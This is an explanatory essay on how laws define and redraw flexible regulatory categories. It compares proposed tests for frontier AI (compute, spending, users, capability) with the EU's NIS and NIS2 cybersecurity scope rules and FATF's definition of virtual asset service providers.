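# Flexible regulatory categories for frontier AI services and who sets their boundaries

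## What a flexible category is and who can draw its boundary

A flexible regulatory category is a legal category that lets someone other than its creators draw or redraw its boundary. A legislature, or a group of states making a treaty, describes a class of businesses or products in general terms, and a minister, an agency or each national government then decides which ones belong to it. Lawmakers tend to choose this design when they expect what they regulate to change faster than they can amend the text. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, is a recent and awkward candidate for such a category.

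A law that treats frontier models differently from other software needs a test for identifying them. Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Institute for Law & AI) that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without a way to tell which products belong to it. The meaning of "frontier model" is not self-evident. If a statute left it undefined, some firms would comply needlessly, others would break the law because they wrongly thought it didn't apply to them, and courts would have to settle the remaining cases.

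A fixed compute threshold can also go out of date in both directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation, so capable models fall below the threshold. Growing budgets have the opposite effect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many ordinary ones. The danger from a model can change too. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call frontier AI a "dynamic category", partly because a model that once deserved scrutiny may stop deserving it as society's defences improve.

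Bullock and colleagues recount that American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. Commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Then the unit of measurement stopped being meaningful, so the power to change the number was of little use, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

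There is also no agreed name for what an AI law should cover. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by danger, as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and acknowledge that this is too imprecise for a regulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defines them by comparison, as models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar comparison but includes whole systems as well as models. A comparative definition adjusts automatically as the field advances, but it also stops covering older models that are still dangerous. "Frontier AI service" is looser than any of these terms. It describes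 access to a highly capable general-purpose model, offered to users or businesses through an app or a programming interface. It is not a settled legal term, and laws mostly refer to models or developers instead.

### Model, developer or service

The choice between those words decides who has duties. For example, an invented company called Alder spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research. Its largest model took 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and only Alder's staff use it, to trade on financial markets. The public knows Alder for its chatbot, which has 60 million users and runs on a small model trained with a hundredth as much computation. A second firm, Birch, trains no models. It rents Alder's small model through a programming interface and sells a recruitment tool built on it.

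A law on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations covers the trading model but not the chatbot. A law on developers that spend over $1 billion a year covers all of Alder, including its security and staff vetting, but not Birch. A law on services with more than 50 million users covers the chatbot but not the trading model. Only a law on uses, such as AI in hiring, covers Birch, and it may also cover every employer that buys Birch's tool.

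Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the developer. They say much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. For example, a firm may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. They add that a firm's spending changes more slowly than its products and is easier for officials without technical training to follow. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue against regulating uses of AI by citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill so broad, on their reading, that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

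A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and that the manoeuvre would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They are less comfortable with dangerous capabilities spreading to firms well behind the frontier, and concede that they have no very good answer to this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a state working group had published three weeks earlier, took the opposite view of developer-level thresholds, calling generic ones "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". Ball and Ramakrishnan think it worth considering a compromise in which one sufficiently large model brings the developer under the law and the duties then extend to everything the developer does.

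### Compute thresholds and other tests

Most existing tests count computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which means operations per second. A cluster of chips that sustains 10¹⁹ operations per second needs 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach a total of 10²⁶. A compute threshold is a total above which the law covers a model or presumes that it does. The best-known thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs.

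The early case for counting compute was strong. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, the write-up of a 2023 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted that training compute correlated strongly with capability and was fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Counting compute also spared small developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that "scaling laws", the regular relation between a model's inputs and its performance, let regulators roughly predict what a planned model could do.

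The relation between training computation and capability has loosened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and its results improve as it spends more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Other developers soon copied the approach. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to inference, the computation used to run a model after training. It also repeats a list of ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

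Even counting the compute used in training is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generated synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer had to repeat. It is also unclear whether all customer use counts as training if the model keeps learning from it. A regulator can settle these questions, but must do so in writing and in advance. *The California Report* observes that data centre operators could in principle confirm a developer's figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that every jurisdiction it surveyed relies on what developers report and has no independent technical means of checking it.

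A usable test should bear some relation to risk, let a company tell in advance whether the law covers it, and let an outsider check the company's conclusion, but no common test does all three well.

| Test | Can a company tell in advance? | Can an outsider check? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, nearly: developers plan it before a run | In principle; in practice regulators take the developer's figure | Loosely, and less well than before 2024 |
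| Training cost | Yes, apart from movements in the price of compute | Partly, from accounts and market prices | Weakly; cheaper compute erodes it |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts, if the law groups connected firms | Indirectly; it measures the size of the firm |
| Number of users | Not before launch | Only with access to the company's records | For harms that grow with use, not for rare catastrophes |
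| Measured capability | No; training has to finish first | Yes, with access to the model, though experts dispute the measures | Better than the others, where the measurements are sound |
| Intended use | For a specialised product, yes; for a general model, hardly | Stated purpose, yes; actual use, seldom | For known harms; it misses dangers that arise in training |

Lawmakers therefore combine tests, and whether they join them with "or" or "and" affects which models are covered. Bullock and colleagues use the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* one that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024, which guarded against efficient models escaping the law by staying under the compute threshold. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation,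 the final version covered models above 10²⁶ operations *and* above $100 million in training cost, so that small firms would not be covered merely because computation had become cheaper. The cost floor excluded nobody when it was drafted, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million, but it would have had an effect later as prices fell.

Bullock and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Using measured capability instead would remove one of those proxies, but capability can't be measured in time to govern training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. *The California Report* concludes that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an inexpensive first filter for deciding whom to examine more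 closely. That seems right, but someone would still have to carry out the closer examination.

### Precise rules and broad standards

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts precise rules, such as "no more than 70 miles per hour", with broad principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which the driver has to interpret and an official judges case by case. Such principles are also called standards, but the paper uses that word only for voluntary technical documents. Rules give certainty and are cheaper to enforce than principles, but they become outdated quickly and encourage firms to tick boxes or look for loopholes. Principles last longer and let companies devise better ways of complying, but they leave room for arbitrary decisions and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

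Schuett and colleagues would start regulating frontier AI with principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and supervise companies closely. They would turn the principles into rules as good practice emerges. Their proposal rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing, and safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives diverge from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The few companies concerned are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that if some of these assumptions are wrong, relying more on rules might be better. They also note that regulation can move from rules to principles, as American nuclear regulation began to do in the 1990s.

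These points concern what a regulated company must do, and they apply only partly to the question of which companies the law regulates. A regulated developer can argue with its supervisor about what "acceptable" means, but a developer that does not know whether the law covers it may have no supervisor to argue with. A mid-sized firm near the boundary is also less able to bear that uncertainty than the largest developers. For scope, Schuett and colleagues describe something closer to a rule followed by judgment, in which a compute threshold identifies candidates and risk assessments then determine which of them have additional obligations.

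An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* sets out criteria for a good boundary. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, Anderljung and colleagues want a definition that excludes harmless cases, includes dangerous ones, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. They add two criteria for frontier AI. The definition should cover only models for which there is good reason to suspect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and developers should be able to apply it before building a model. Precision conflicts with flexibility, and the two frontier AI criteria conflict because developers cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities before training it.

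The appendix goes through several designs:

- An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it. The list might prove too rigid for the pace of the field, or grow by "regulatory creep" until it burdened harmless development. A legislature could restrain the growth by naming factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of harm, though the estimates would be contentious.
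- A compute threshold could fall over time by formula, as models improve on standard benchmarks, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation.
- The law could cover only models expected to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. That line would move by itself, but a model trained with less compute and a cleverer algorithm could be the riskier of the two, and a regulator would struggle to see it coming.

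Anderljung and colleagues are optimistic that a sufficiently precise definition is possible, but they write that "none … seem fully satisfying" of the approaches they describe, and they don't definitely recommend any of them. They are firmest that small and academic developers should have a clear assurance that the law does not apply to them, perhaps through a blanket exemption below 10²⁶ operations.

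### Who draws the line

If no test stays right for long, it matters a great deal who can replace it. Six arrangements are possible.

- The legislature writes the test into the statute. Bullock and colleagues credit this with greater democratic legitimacy and better protection against legal challenge, at the price of a new statute for every correction.
- A minister sets the test by decree, under a power that the legislature has delegated. This can be quick, and it places the choice with a politician.
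- An agency sets the test by a general rule. It can draw on specialist staff and amend the rule more easily than a legislature can amend a law, though in the United States consultation alone can take from several months to several years, and the courts have lately grown stricter about unstated delegations.
- An agency designates a named model, company or service. It can then catch one exceptional case without moving the line for everybody else, but has to justify each decision separately.
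- Several countries agree on a shared text, and each decides what the text covers on its own territory.
- The company classifies itself and notifies the authority. It has the best information and the strongest motive to come out just under the line, so this depends on a precise test and on somebody checking.

Most real schemes mix these, and the scope of the delegated power varies as much as who holds it. Under the final version of SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold from 2027, with the old threshold remaining in force until the agency acted. The agency could not have changed the $100 million floor or replaced compute with another measure. Biden's order went much further and told the Department of Commerce to define, and keep updating, the whole "set of technical conditions". Only this broader kind of power would have helped with the supercomputers.

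Broad discretion over a category's boundary lets regulators move it as needed, but it also lets jurisdictions draw it differently, even when their headline thresholds are similar. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider American states that all adopt similar compute thresholds but differ on details such as whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The same model could then be covered by the law in one state but not in another.

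## Essential services in EU cybersecurity law, identified by each country

The EU faced a version of the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined for American states when 28 countries applied one loosely worded category. The category came from the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Directive, a 2016 cybersecurity law. An EU directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. This one required states to make "operators of essential services", such as power companies, railways and hospitals, protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It did not list those operators or set a numerical threshold that would let a company work out whether it was one. Each government decided which services were essential on its territory and then identified the companies that provided them.

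### How a government identified an operator

Annex II of the directive listed seven sectors in which to look: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructures such as stock exchanges, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. It divided energy into electricity, oil and gas, divided transport into air, rail, water and road, and gave the types of company that might qualify. Using these headings, a government wrote its own list of essential services. It then applied three criteria from Article 5(2) to the companies that provided them:

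- The company provides a service that is essential for critical social or economic activities.
- The service depends on network and information systems.
- An incident would have a significant disruptive effect on the service.

The fullest account of how governments used these criteria is the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)546* (2019), a review the directive required. Many governments assumed that companies in a digital economy met the second criterion, though some made detailed assessments or asked companies to rate their own dependence. The third criterion therefore largely determined which companies qualified. Article 6 required governments to weigh factors such as the number of users and the company's market share, as well as sector-specific factors such as how many transactions a bank handles in a year. It set no thresholds for users or market share, so governments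 that wanted them had to choose their own.

The directive also required only minimum harmonisation, so a government could cover sectors that Annex II left out and impose stricter requirements on its operators than the directive did. Article 5(4) was the main safeguard against the resulting differences. If a potential operator provided services in more than one member state, the government had to consult the other states concerned before making its decision.

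Governments also organised the work differently. Most delegated part of it to the ministries and agencies responsible for each sector, while one central authority gave guidance and collected the results. A few gave all the work to a single authority, and a few let each sector's authority devise its own method. Officials who favoured a single authority told the European Commission that companies were reluctant to be frank with their usual regulator, in case it used the information for other purposes. But sector regulators generally understood their industries better than a central authority did.

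In most countries, the authorities identified which companies provided essential services. Elsewhere, companies had to check whether they met the criteria and report themselves, which works only if the fine for failing to report is large enough. The Commission thought the two methods should in principle give similar results, provided that the rules and thresholds were explicit. Often they were not, and France, for example, reported having no official thresholds.

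### The 2019 review

The Commission gathered its evidence between November 2018 and September 2019. It used a standard form prepared by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, along with meetings with national officials, a workshop, and interviews with authorities in nine countries. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) lists these countries as Germany, Estonia, Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. The Commission then compared the countries' methods, their lists of services and thresholds, and the number of operators each had identified.

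Only 15 countries had sent the Commission substantial information by the November 2018 deadline. In July 2019 the Commission began formal proceedings against six countries whose data still had gaps. When it published the review in October, 23 countries had supplied everything the directive required, but Austria, Belgium and Slovenia had still not reported how many operators they had identified.

A more basic gap was that the directive did not require governments to tell the European Commission which companies they had identified. The Commission therefore couldn't check whether two similar companies in different countries were both covered. It had to infer uneven treatment from lists, thresholds and totals.

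Countries listed between 12 and 87 services, with an average of 35, and a country's size explained little of the difference. Some of the difference came only from wording. Estonia's single entry for electricity, "electricity supply", could cover almost any company in the industry, while Bulgaria divided the same industry into six services. A longer list did not necessarily cover more companies. Poland listed 87 services and identified 142 operators, while Germany listed 15 and identified 573.

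Other differences were real omissions. Portugal listed the companies that transmit and distribute electricity but not those that generate it, which Denmark included. France listed seven rail services, including the maintenance of rolling stock, while Finland listed two and Italy and the Netherlands listed none. The Commission called such differences "consistency gaps" and found them in every sector and every country. It stressed that a gap did not necessarily breach the directive, which had left the choice to governments.

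The number of operators varied still more, from 20 in Cyprus to 10,897 in Finland. The 25 countries that reported any operators averaged 633, but Finland, whose method included a very large part of the health sector, accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. Without Finland, the average falls to about 205. The median country, France, had 127.

Large differences remain even after allowing for this. Larger countries tended to identify more operators, but Portugal reported 1,250 and the more populous Netherlands 42. The number of operators per million inhabitants ranged from 0.3 to 29 in energy and, among countries that identified any banks, from 0.07 to 51 in banking. Some of the countries that identified no banks argued that EU financial law already imposed equivalent duties and so applied instead of the directive. Others made the opposite mistake and identified internet access and telephone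 companies, which the directive had left to telecoms law. Governments therefore disagreed about which law applied as well as which companies mattered.

### One DNS provider in sixteen countries

The thresholds show most directly how countries could treat the same company differently. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. An authoritative DNS provider keeps the official records for its customers' domain names. Suppose a provider called Cedar keeps them for 120,000 domains, and every country counts all of those domains. The European Commission published the digital infrastructure thresholds of 16 countries, under which Cedar's position would have been as follows.

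| Country | Threshold for an authoritative DNS provider | Does Cedar pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | more than 1,000 domains | Yes |
| Malta | 7,800 domains | Yes |
| Sweden | 25,000 domains | Yes |
| Austria, Ireland | 50,000 domains | Yes |
| Denmark, Poland | 100,000 domains | Yes |
| Germany, United Kingdom | 250,000 domains | No |
| Croatia | only the DNS service for the country's own top-level domain | No |
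| Estonia, Finland | service not listed | No |
| France | no official threshold | Unclear |
| Cyprus, Lithuania, Luxembourg | users or market share, inhabitants, or contracts | Depends on other figures |

In some countries, passing the threshold did not automatically make a company an operator, because the threshold was one criterion among several or was used only for initial screening. One country used a formula to score companies on seven factors, four about the company and three about the effect of an incident, and identified any company that scored high enough as an operator. Two countries with the same threshold could therefore reach different decisions about Cedar.

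Each country's number makes some sense on its own, since a provider with 7,800 domains may matter a good deal in Malta and very little in Germany. That works for a provider whose customers are all in one country, but Cedar's customers are spread across Europe and may depend on the same servers. An attack on those servers could cut off German and Polish websites together, although only Poland's threshold would have brought Cedar into consideration. The Commission gave the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that reached more than 150 countries and infected an estimated 200,000 computers in a single day in May 2017.

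Uneven coverage also affects competition. If Cedar has to pay for security measures and a rival of the same size in another country does not, the rival can charge less. A company active in several countries may face several sets of duties, because minimum harmonisation let each government add its own.

### Why governments did not consult each other

Article 5(4) was meant for companies like Cedar, and under it Polish officials should have asked their counterparts in Germany and elsewhere how important Cedar was to them before identifying it. According to the European Commission, very few authorities contacted anyone abroad, and only two countries did so comprehensively. Most of the others that did asked about only a handful of companies.

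National officials told the Commission that they valued the consultation procedure, and some worried about what would happen without it, but they had practical reasons for not using it. Countries that finished their lists early had nobody to consult, because their neighbours were still working on theirs. Some governments treated the names of operators as classified, and there was no secure way to send them. A company active throughout Europe required consultations with many governments.

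Governments also disagreed about what the procedure was for. Some saw it as a way to inform each other, and others as a way to align their thresholds and requirements. The directive's preamble suggested a third purpose, which was to jointly assess how critical the company was. If two governments approached a third about the same company, the third might be unable to match the rules of both, even if it was willing to cooperate.

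Secure communications and a common timetable would have removed some of these obstacles, but they would not have settled disagreements between governments that wanted different thresholds. National officials met in the Cooperation Group, which could issue guidance but could not overrule a government's decision.

### What national choice achieved

Governments also used this freedom to act on risks that the EU had missed. Eleven of the 28 countries listed essential services outside the sectors of Annex II, and seven of them had already identified a total of 157 operators of those services. Five countries included information infrastructure such as data centres and server farms. Four included insurers and other financial companies, four included electronic government services, three included heating, three included wastewater, and one included collective catering.

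This led the European Commission to ask whether Annex II was still adequate. The directive's replacement later included data centres, wastewater, postal services and public administration, but states did not have to apply it until October 2024. A government that had added data centres by 2019 was therefore about five years ahead of the common rules. The drawback was that data centres in those five countries could have duties that their competitors elsewhere did not.

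National identification also let governments include small but important companies. A rural emergency service may have few users, yet people could die if its systems failed, and a supply chain can depend on a minor firm that any size threshold would miss. To address this, one country was exploring criteria based on how critical a service was. The Commission credited the identification process with prompting almost every government to examine the risks in its critical industries. But it found "a considerable degree of fragmentation" in who was covered, and attributed this partly to the directive's design and partly to how governments had applied it.

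### The size rule in NIS2

The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2020, after visiting all 27 remaining member states and interviewing 117 authorities, 136 operators and 18 digital service providers. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)823* (2020), the directive did not cover some major hospitals in one country, while in another it applied to almost every healthcare provider. The Commission also found faults that had little to do with scope. Governments were very reluctant to penalise companies that broke the rules, gave their authorities very different resources, and did not share information systematically.

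The Commission considered leaving the directive alone, issuing more guidance, amending parts of it, or changing its structure. The amendments could have added common thresholds while keeping the basic approach. The Commission preferred the structural change, which abolished the duty to identify operators. None of the options had the Commission itself name the companies, an arrangement the EU later chose for AI models with systemic risk.

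The decision is evidence against one form of national discretion, in which governments chose the services, measures and thresholds, nobody could settle their disagreements, and governments did not have to reveal which companies they had picked. National identification might have worked with common thresholds and a shared register of names, but the EU never tried that. The 2019 review showed that coverage was uneven, but it did not measure whether the companies left out were less secure or how much damage the unevenness had done.

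The replacement, NIS2, became law in December 2022 and covers 18 sectors. The directive itself now sets the central test for who is covered. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restates this test, which includes entities of the listed types that are medium-sized or larger under the EU's standard definition. Broadly, that means at least 50 staff, or a turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. A company can usually apply the test itself, without needing to be designated, and must then give its details to the national authority.

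NIS2 divides these entities into "essential" and "important" ones, and authorities supervise the essential ones more closely. The size rule has exceptions. NIS2 covers DNS providers and the registries that run top-level domains such as .de regardless of their size. Governments can also add smaller entities in the listed sectors, for example if one is the country's only provider of a vital service.

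National governments still identify entities under a companion directive on physical threats to critical services, and NIS2 automatically covers those entities. Governments have been slow to act on this directive too. Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU* reported in April 2026 that the Commission was taking seven countries to court for failing to put it into national law.

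For Cedar, NIS2 removes the differences in the table. Cedar is covered throughout the EU whether it manages 1,000 domains or a million, and it answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it has its main establishment. The UK has since left the EU and sets its own rules.

The new rule also reaches far more companies. France reported 127 operators in 2019, and its government expects NIS2 to cover more than 18,000 companies, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The size rule accounts for only part of the increase, because the number of sectors rose from seven to 18 at the same time.

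Size is easier to check than importance, but it is a cruder test. A company with 60 staff in a listed sector is covered even if its failure would inconvenience few people, while a firm with 20 staff that several hospitals depend on is left out unless the government adds it. A company that grows past the size limit is covered automatically, but adding a new kind of business to the common list now requires amending the EU law. In the meantime, governments can cover it under their own laws, with the same uneven results as before.

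### Late national laws

A directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, so the size rule took effect in each country only when that country passed a law. Only four countries met the deadline of 17 October 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *NIS2*. In November the European Commission sent formal letters to the other 23. By January 2025, six countries had the necessary laws, The Record reported.

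Progress then sped up, but some countries took far longer than others. The Commission warned 19 countries again in May 2025, and in August Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) reported that eight had yet to adopt the rules. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice, seeking a lump sum from each and a daily penalty until they complied, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures*.

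All 28 countries had notified the Commission of their laws implementing the first directive within 16 months of its 2018 deadline, but four had still not done so for NIS2 more than 20 months after its deadline. NIS2 covers many more industries, which may explain part of the delay.

Politics was a separate cause of delay in France. Alliancy's *Le retard français sur NIS 2 pourrait coûter des millions d'euros* explained that the government had put NIS2 and the directive on physical threats into a single bill, which stalled over a clause about "backdoors", hidden means of access to encrypted messages. The National Assembly passed the bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November 2026, after deleting the clause. According to ChannelNews, a joint committee of both chambers still had to consider it before it could become law. A French wastewater company could therefore still have no NIS2 duties two years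 after they began to apply to a comparable company in a country that met the deadline.

These delays matter because legal duties seem to affect what companies do. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) summarises a report in which organisations in critical sectors named complying with regulation as their main reason for investing in cybersecurity. The same report gives EU countries an average score of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's cybersecurity index and finds signs that they are converging. But the index measures governments' capabilities and resources. A country could score well while covering few companies, so the convergence does not show that coverage has become more even.

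### The amendments proposed in 2026

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amending NIS2, partly because the rule for which companies it covers was meant to apply automatically but had needed interpretation. The Commission acknowledged difficulties in determining which healthcare providers, electricity producers, hydrogen companies and chemical companies were covered. For example, a furniture maker with 80 staff and solar panels on its roof generates electricity, so it might be unsure whether the directive covers it as an electricity producer. Under the proposal, the directive would cover electricity producers only if their total generating capacity exceeded one megawatt. Governments used to choose sector-specific thresholds like this for themselves, but this one would be the same across the EU.

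The proposal would also widen the category to cover providers of the EU's new digital identity wallets, whatever their size, and all types of operators of undersea data cables, some of which are now outside NIS2.

The proposal also creates a class of "small mid-caps", which heise online's *Cybersecurity* describes as companies that are too big to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Most would become "important" instead of "essential", so authorities would supervise them less closely. The minimum size for being covered would not change, as the law firm Freshfields points out. About 22,500 companies would benefit, which is more than all the operators that the 28 countries had reported in 2019 (fewer than 16,000).

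The proposal would also limit minimum harmonisation. Where the Commission has laid down detailed security measures for a type of company, governments could no longer add their own technical requirements. They could still go beyond the directive in other respects. ENISA would keep a register of all essential and important entities and the countries where each operates. Officials could use it to compare similar companies, which the Commission was unable to do in 2019.

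These changes will not happen quickly. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) shows that national governments were due to start examining the NIS2 amendments only at the end of May. The European Parliament planned to vote on an accompanying cybersecurity regulation in March 2027 (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Once the amendments become EU law, every country will have to change its own law again.

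The amendments would also remove the smallest DNS providers from the directive by applying the ordinary size rule to them. EUbusiness reports that all the changes together would ease compliance for 28,700 companies, including 6,200 micro or small enterprises. If Cedar manages its 120,000 domains with 30 staff and modest revenue, the directive would no longer cover it in any member state. A government could still bring it back under the exception for critical small entities, and Germany and Poland might again disagree about whether it qualified.

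## Virtual asset service providers, defined globally and regulated country by country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It gave its members a single worldwide definition of a cryptocurrency business, based on what the business does, and left each country to enact and apply it. The NIS Directive, by contrast, had no common test for deciding which companies were essential. FATF's forty Recommendations are not a treaty, and it cannot license or fine a company. Countries write the Recommendations into their own laws, and FATF and its regional partner bodies, which together cover 205 countries and territories, then check the results.

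FATF's first guidance on cryptocurrency, in 2015, concentrated on businesses that exchanged it for ordinary money. Other firms soon appeared that swapped one cryptocurrency for another and seldom used the banking system. In October 2018 FATF therefore amended Recommendation 15, which deals with new technologies, to define "virtual asset" and "virtual asset service provider" (VASP). An Interpretive Note in June 2019 required countries to assess the risks, license or register VASPs, supervise them, and make them identify customers and report suspicious transactions, much as banks do. Countries must also impose the "travel rule", which requires a firm sending a virtual asset to pass on details of the sender and the recipient.

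### The five activities

A virtual asset is a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer digitally and use for payment or investment. A VASP is a person or company that carries out at least one of five activities as a business and on behalf of somebody else, unless another part of the Recommendations already covers it, as with a bank. FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021) goes through the activities:

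- **Exchange between virtual assets and official currencies.** The operator of a bitcoin cash machine qualifies. So does a trading platform, whether it sells its own coins or executes trades between customers.
- **Exchange between one virtual asset and another**, such as bitcoin for ether.
- **Transfer.** The firm moves an asset from one address or account to another for a customer, for example to pay wages. A transfer between two customers of the same firm counts even if the firm only alters its internal records.
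- **Safekeeping or administration.** The firm holds customers' assets, or the private keys that let someone spend them. It may qualify even if a transaction also needs keys that other people hold.
- **Financial services connected with an issuer's sale of a virtual asset.** Underwriting an initial coin offering, in which a project raises money by selling new tokens, is an example. Merely creating a token is not.

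The words "as a business" exclude a person who occasionally changes coins for a friend, and "on behalf of" excludes a company that moves its own coins between departments. FATF also excludes firms that only supply tools, such as cloud hosts, software developers and makers of devices that store people's keys. A shop that accepts bitcoin is not a VASP, but a company that processes bitcoin payments for shops is. Airline miles are outside the definition because their owners can't resell them.

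A product's name doesn't affect whether the definition covers it. A non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item often sold as art, generally falls outside the definition if people collect it, but inside if they use it for payment or investment. A stablecoin, which is meant to keep its price level with a currency such as the dollar, is always covered, either as a virtual asset or as some other financial asset. FATF settled both points in guidance, without the amendment it would have needed if the definition had been based on the design of bitcoin.

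### Exchanges that claim to have no operator

Decentralised exchanges are harder to classify, because the definition covers only people and companies. Such an exchange is a program that swaps assets automatically on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. FATF does not consider the program a VASP, but anyone who keeps "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement may be one. To identify any such person or company, an authority should ask who profits, who drove the launch, who can change the rules, who holds the data and who could shut the service down. FATF expected very few arrangements to have no VASP at any stage. For those, it suggested that a country could require a regulated VASP to take part.

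The guidance gives no measure of sufficient influence. Suppose a developer launches an exchange, distributes voting tokens to 10,000 users, keeps 8% of the votes and collects a small fee on every trade. The fee and the developer's role in the launch suggest that the developer is a VASP, while an ordinary user with a few tokens is plainly not one. But national authorities have to judge whether the fee and 8% of the votes are enough to make the developer a VASP, and two of them could reasonably disagree.

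Five years later, few authorities had made any such judgment. FATF (2026), in its July update on how countries apply the standards, reports that 132 of 142 respondents had not identified any decentralised arrangement on their territory that qualified as a VASP. Four had imposed licensing or registration requirements on such arrangements, two had licensed or registered any, and one had taken enforcement action. FATF thinks it common for someone to control an arrangement that is called decentralised, and it attributes the low numbers to authorities' lack of expertise and to services that cross borders and often have no legal form. Some of these exchanges may, however, have no operator.

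The guidance is not binding and leaves many other decisions to national authorities. They decide whether a token is a virtual asset or a security and judge NFTs case by case. The definition is a minimum, so countries can also regulate businesses that fall outside it. They can also ban VASPs altogether.

### Progress since 2019

By April 2026, assessors had examined 149 countries and territories against the revised Recommendation 15, and only the Bahamas had earned the top rating.

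| Year | Assessed | Compliant or largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 12 (23%) | 33 | 8 |
| 2023 | 98 | 25 (26%) | 50 | 23 |
| 2024 | 130 | 33 (25%) | 65 | 32 |
| 2025 | 138 | 41 (30%) | 68 | 29 |
| 2026 | 149 | 52 (35%) | 64 | 33 |

The share of assessed countries with a good rating hardly changed until 2024, while the number assessed more than doubled. The share has since risen by about five percentage points a year. At that rate, the last country would comply in about 2039, twenty years after the Interpretive Note.

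Governments' own reports are more encouraging. Of the FATF network's 205 members, 147 answered its 2026 survey and 144 described their general policy. Of those 144, 95 permitted VASPs, 12 prohibited some activities, 21 prohibited them all and 16 had not decided. Excluding those with a full ban or plans for one, 95 of 130 required VASPs to obtain a licence or register, and 76 had licensed or registered at least one. The travel rule has spread fastest. In 2023, 35 of 90 respondents had legislated for it, compared with 91 of 109 in 2026. However, 55 of those 91 had not taken supervisory or enforcement action over it.

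Assessors take a harsher view than governments do. They found satisfactory licensing requirements in only 59 of the 149 places they examined. Timing explains part of the gap, since some ratings date from 2020 and the law may have changed since. But FATF did not verify the survey answers, and a few countries reported inspecting VASPs although they had never licensed or registered one.

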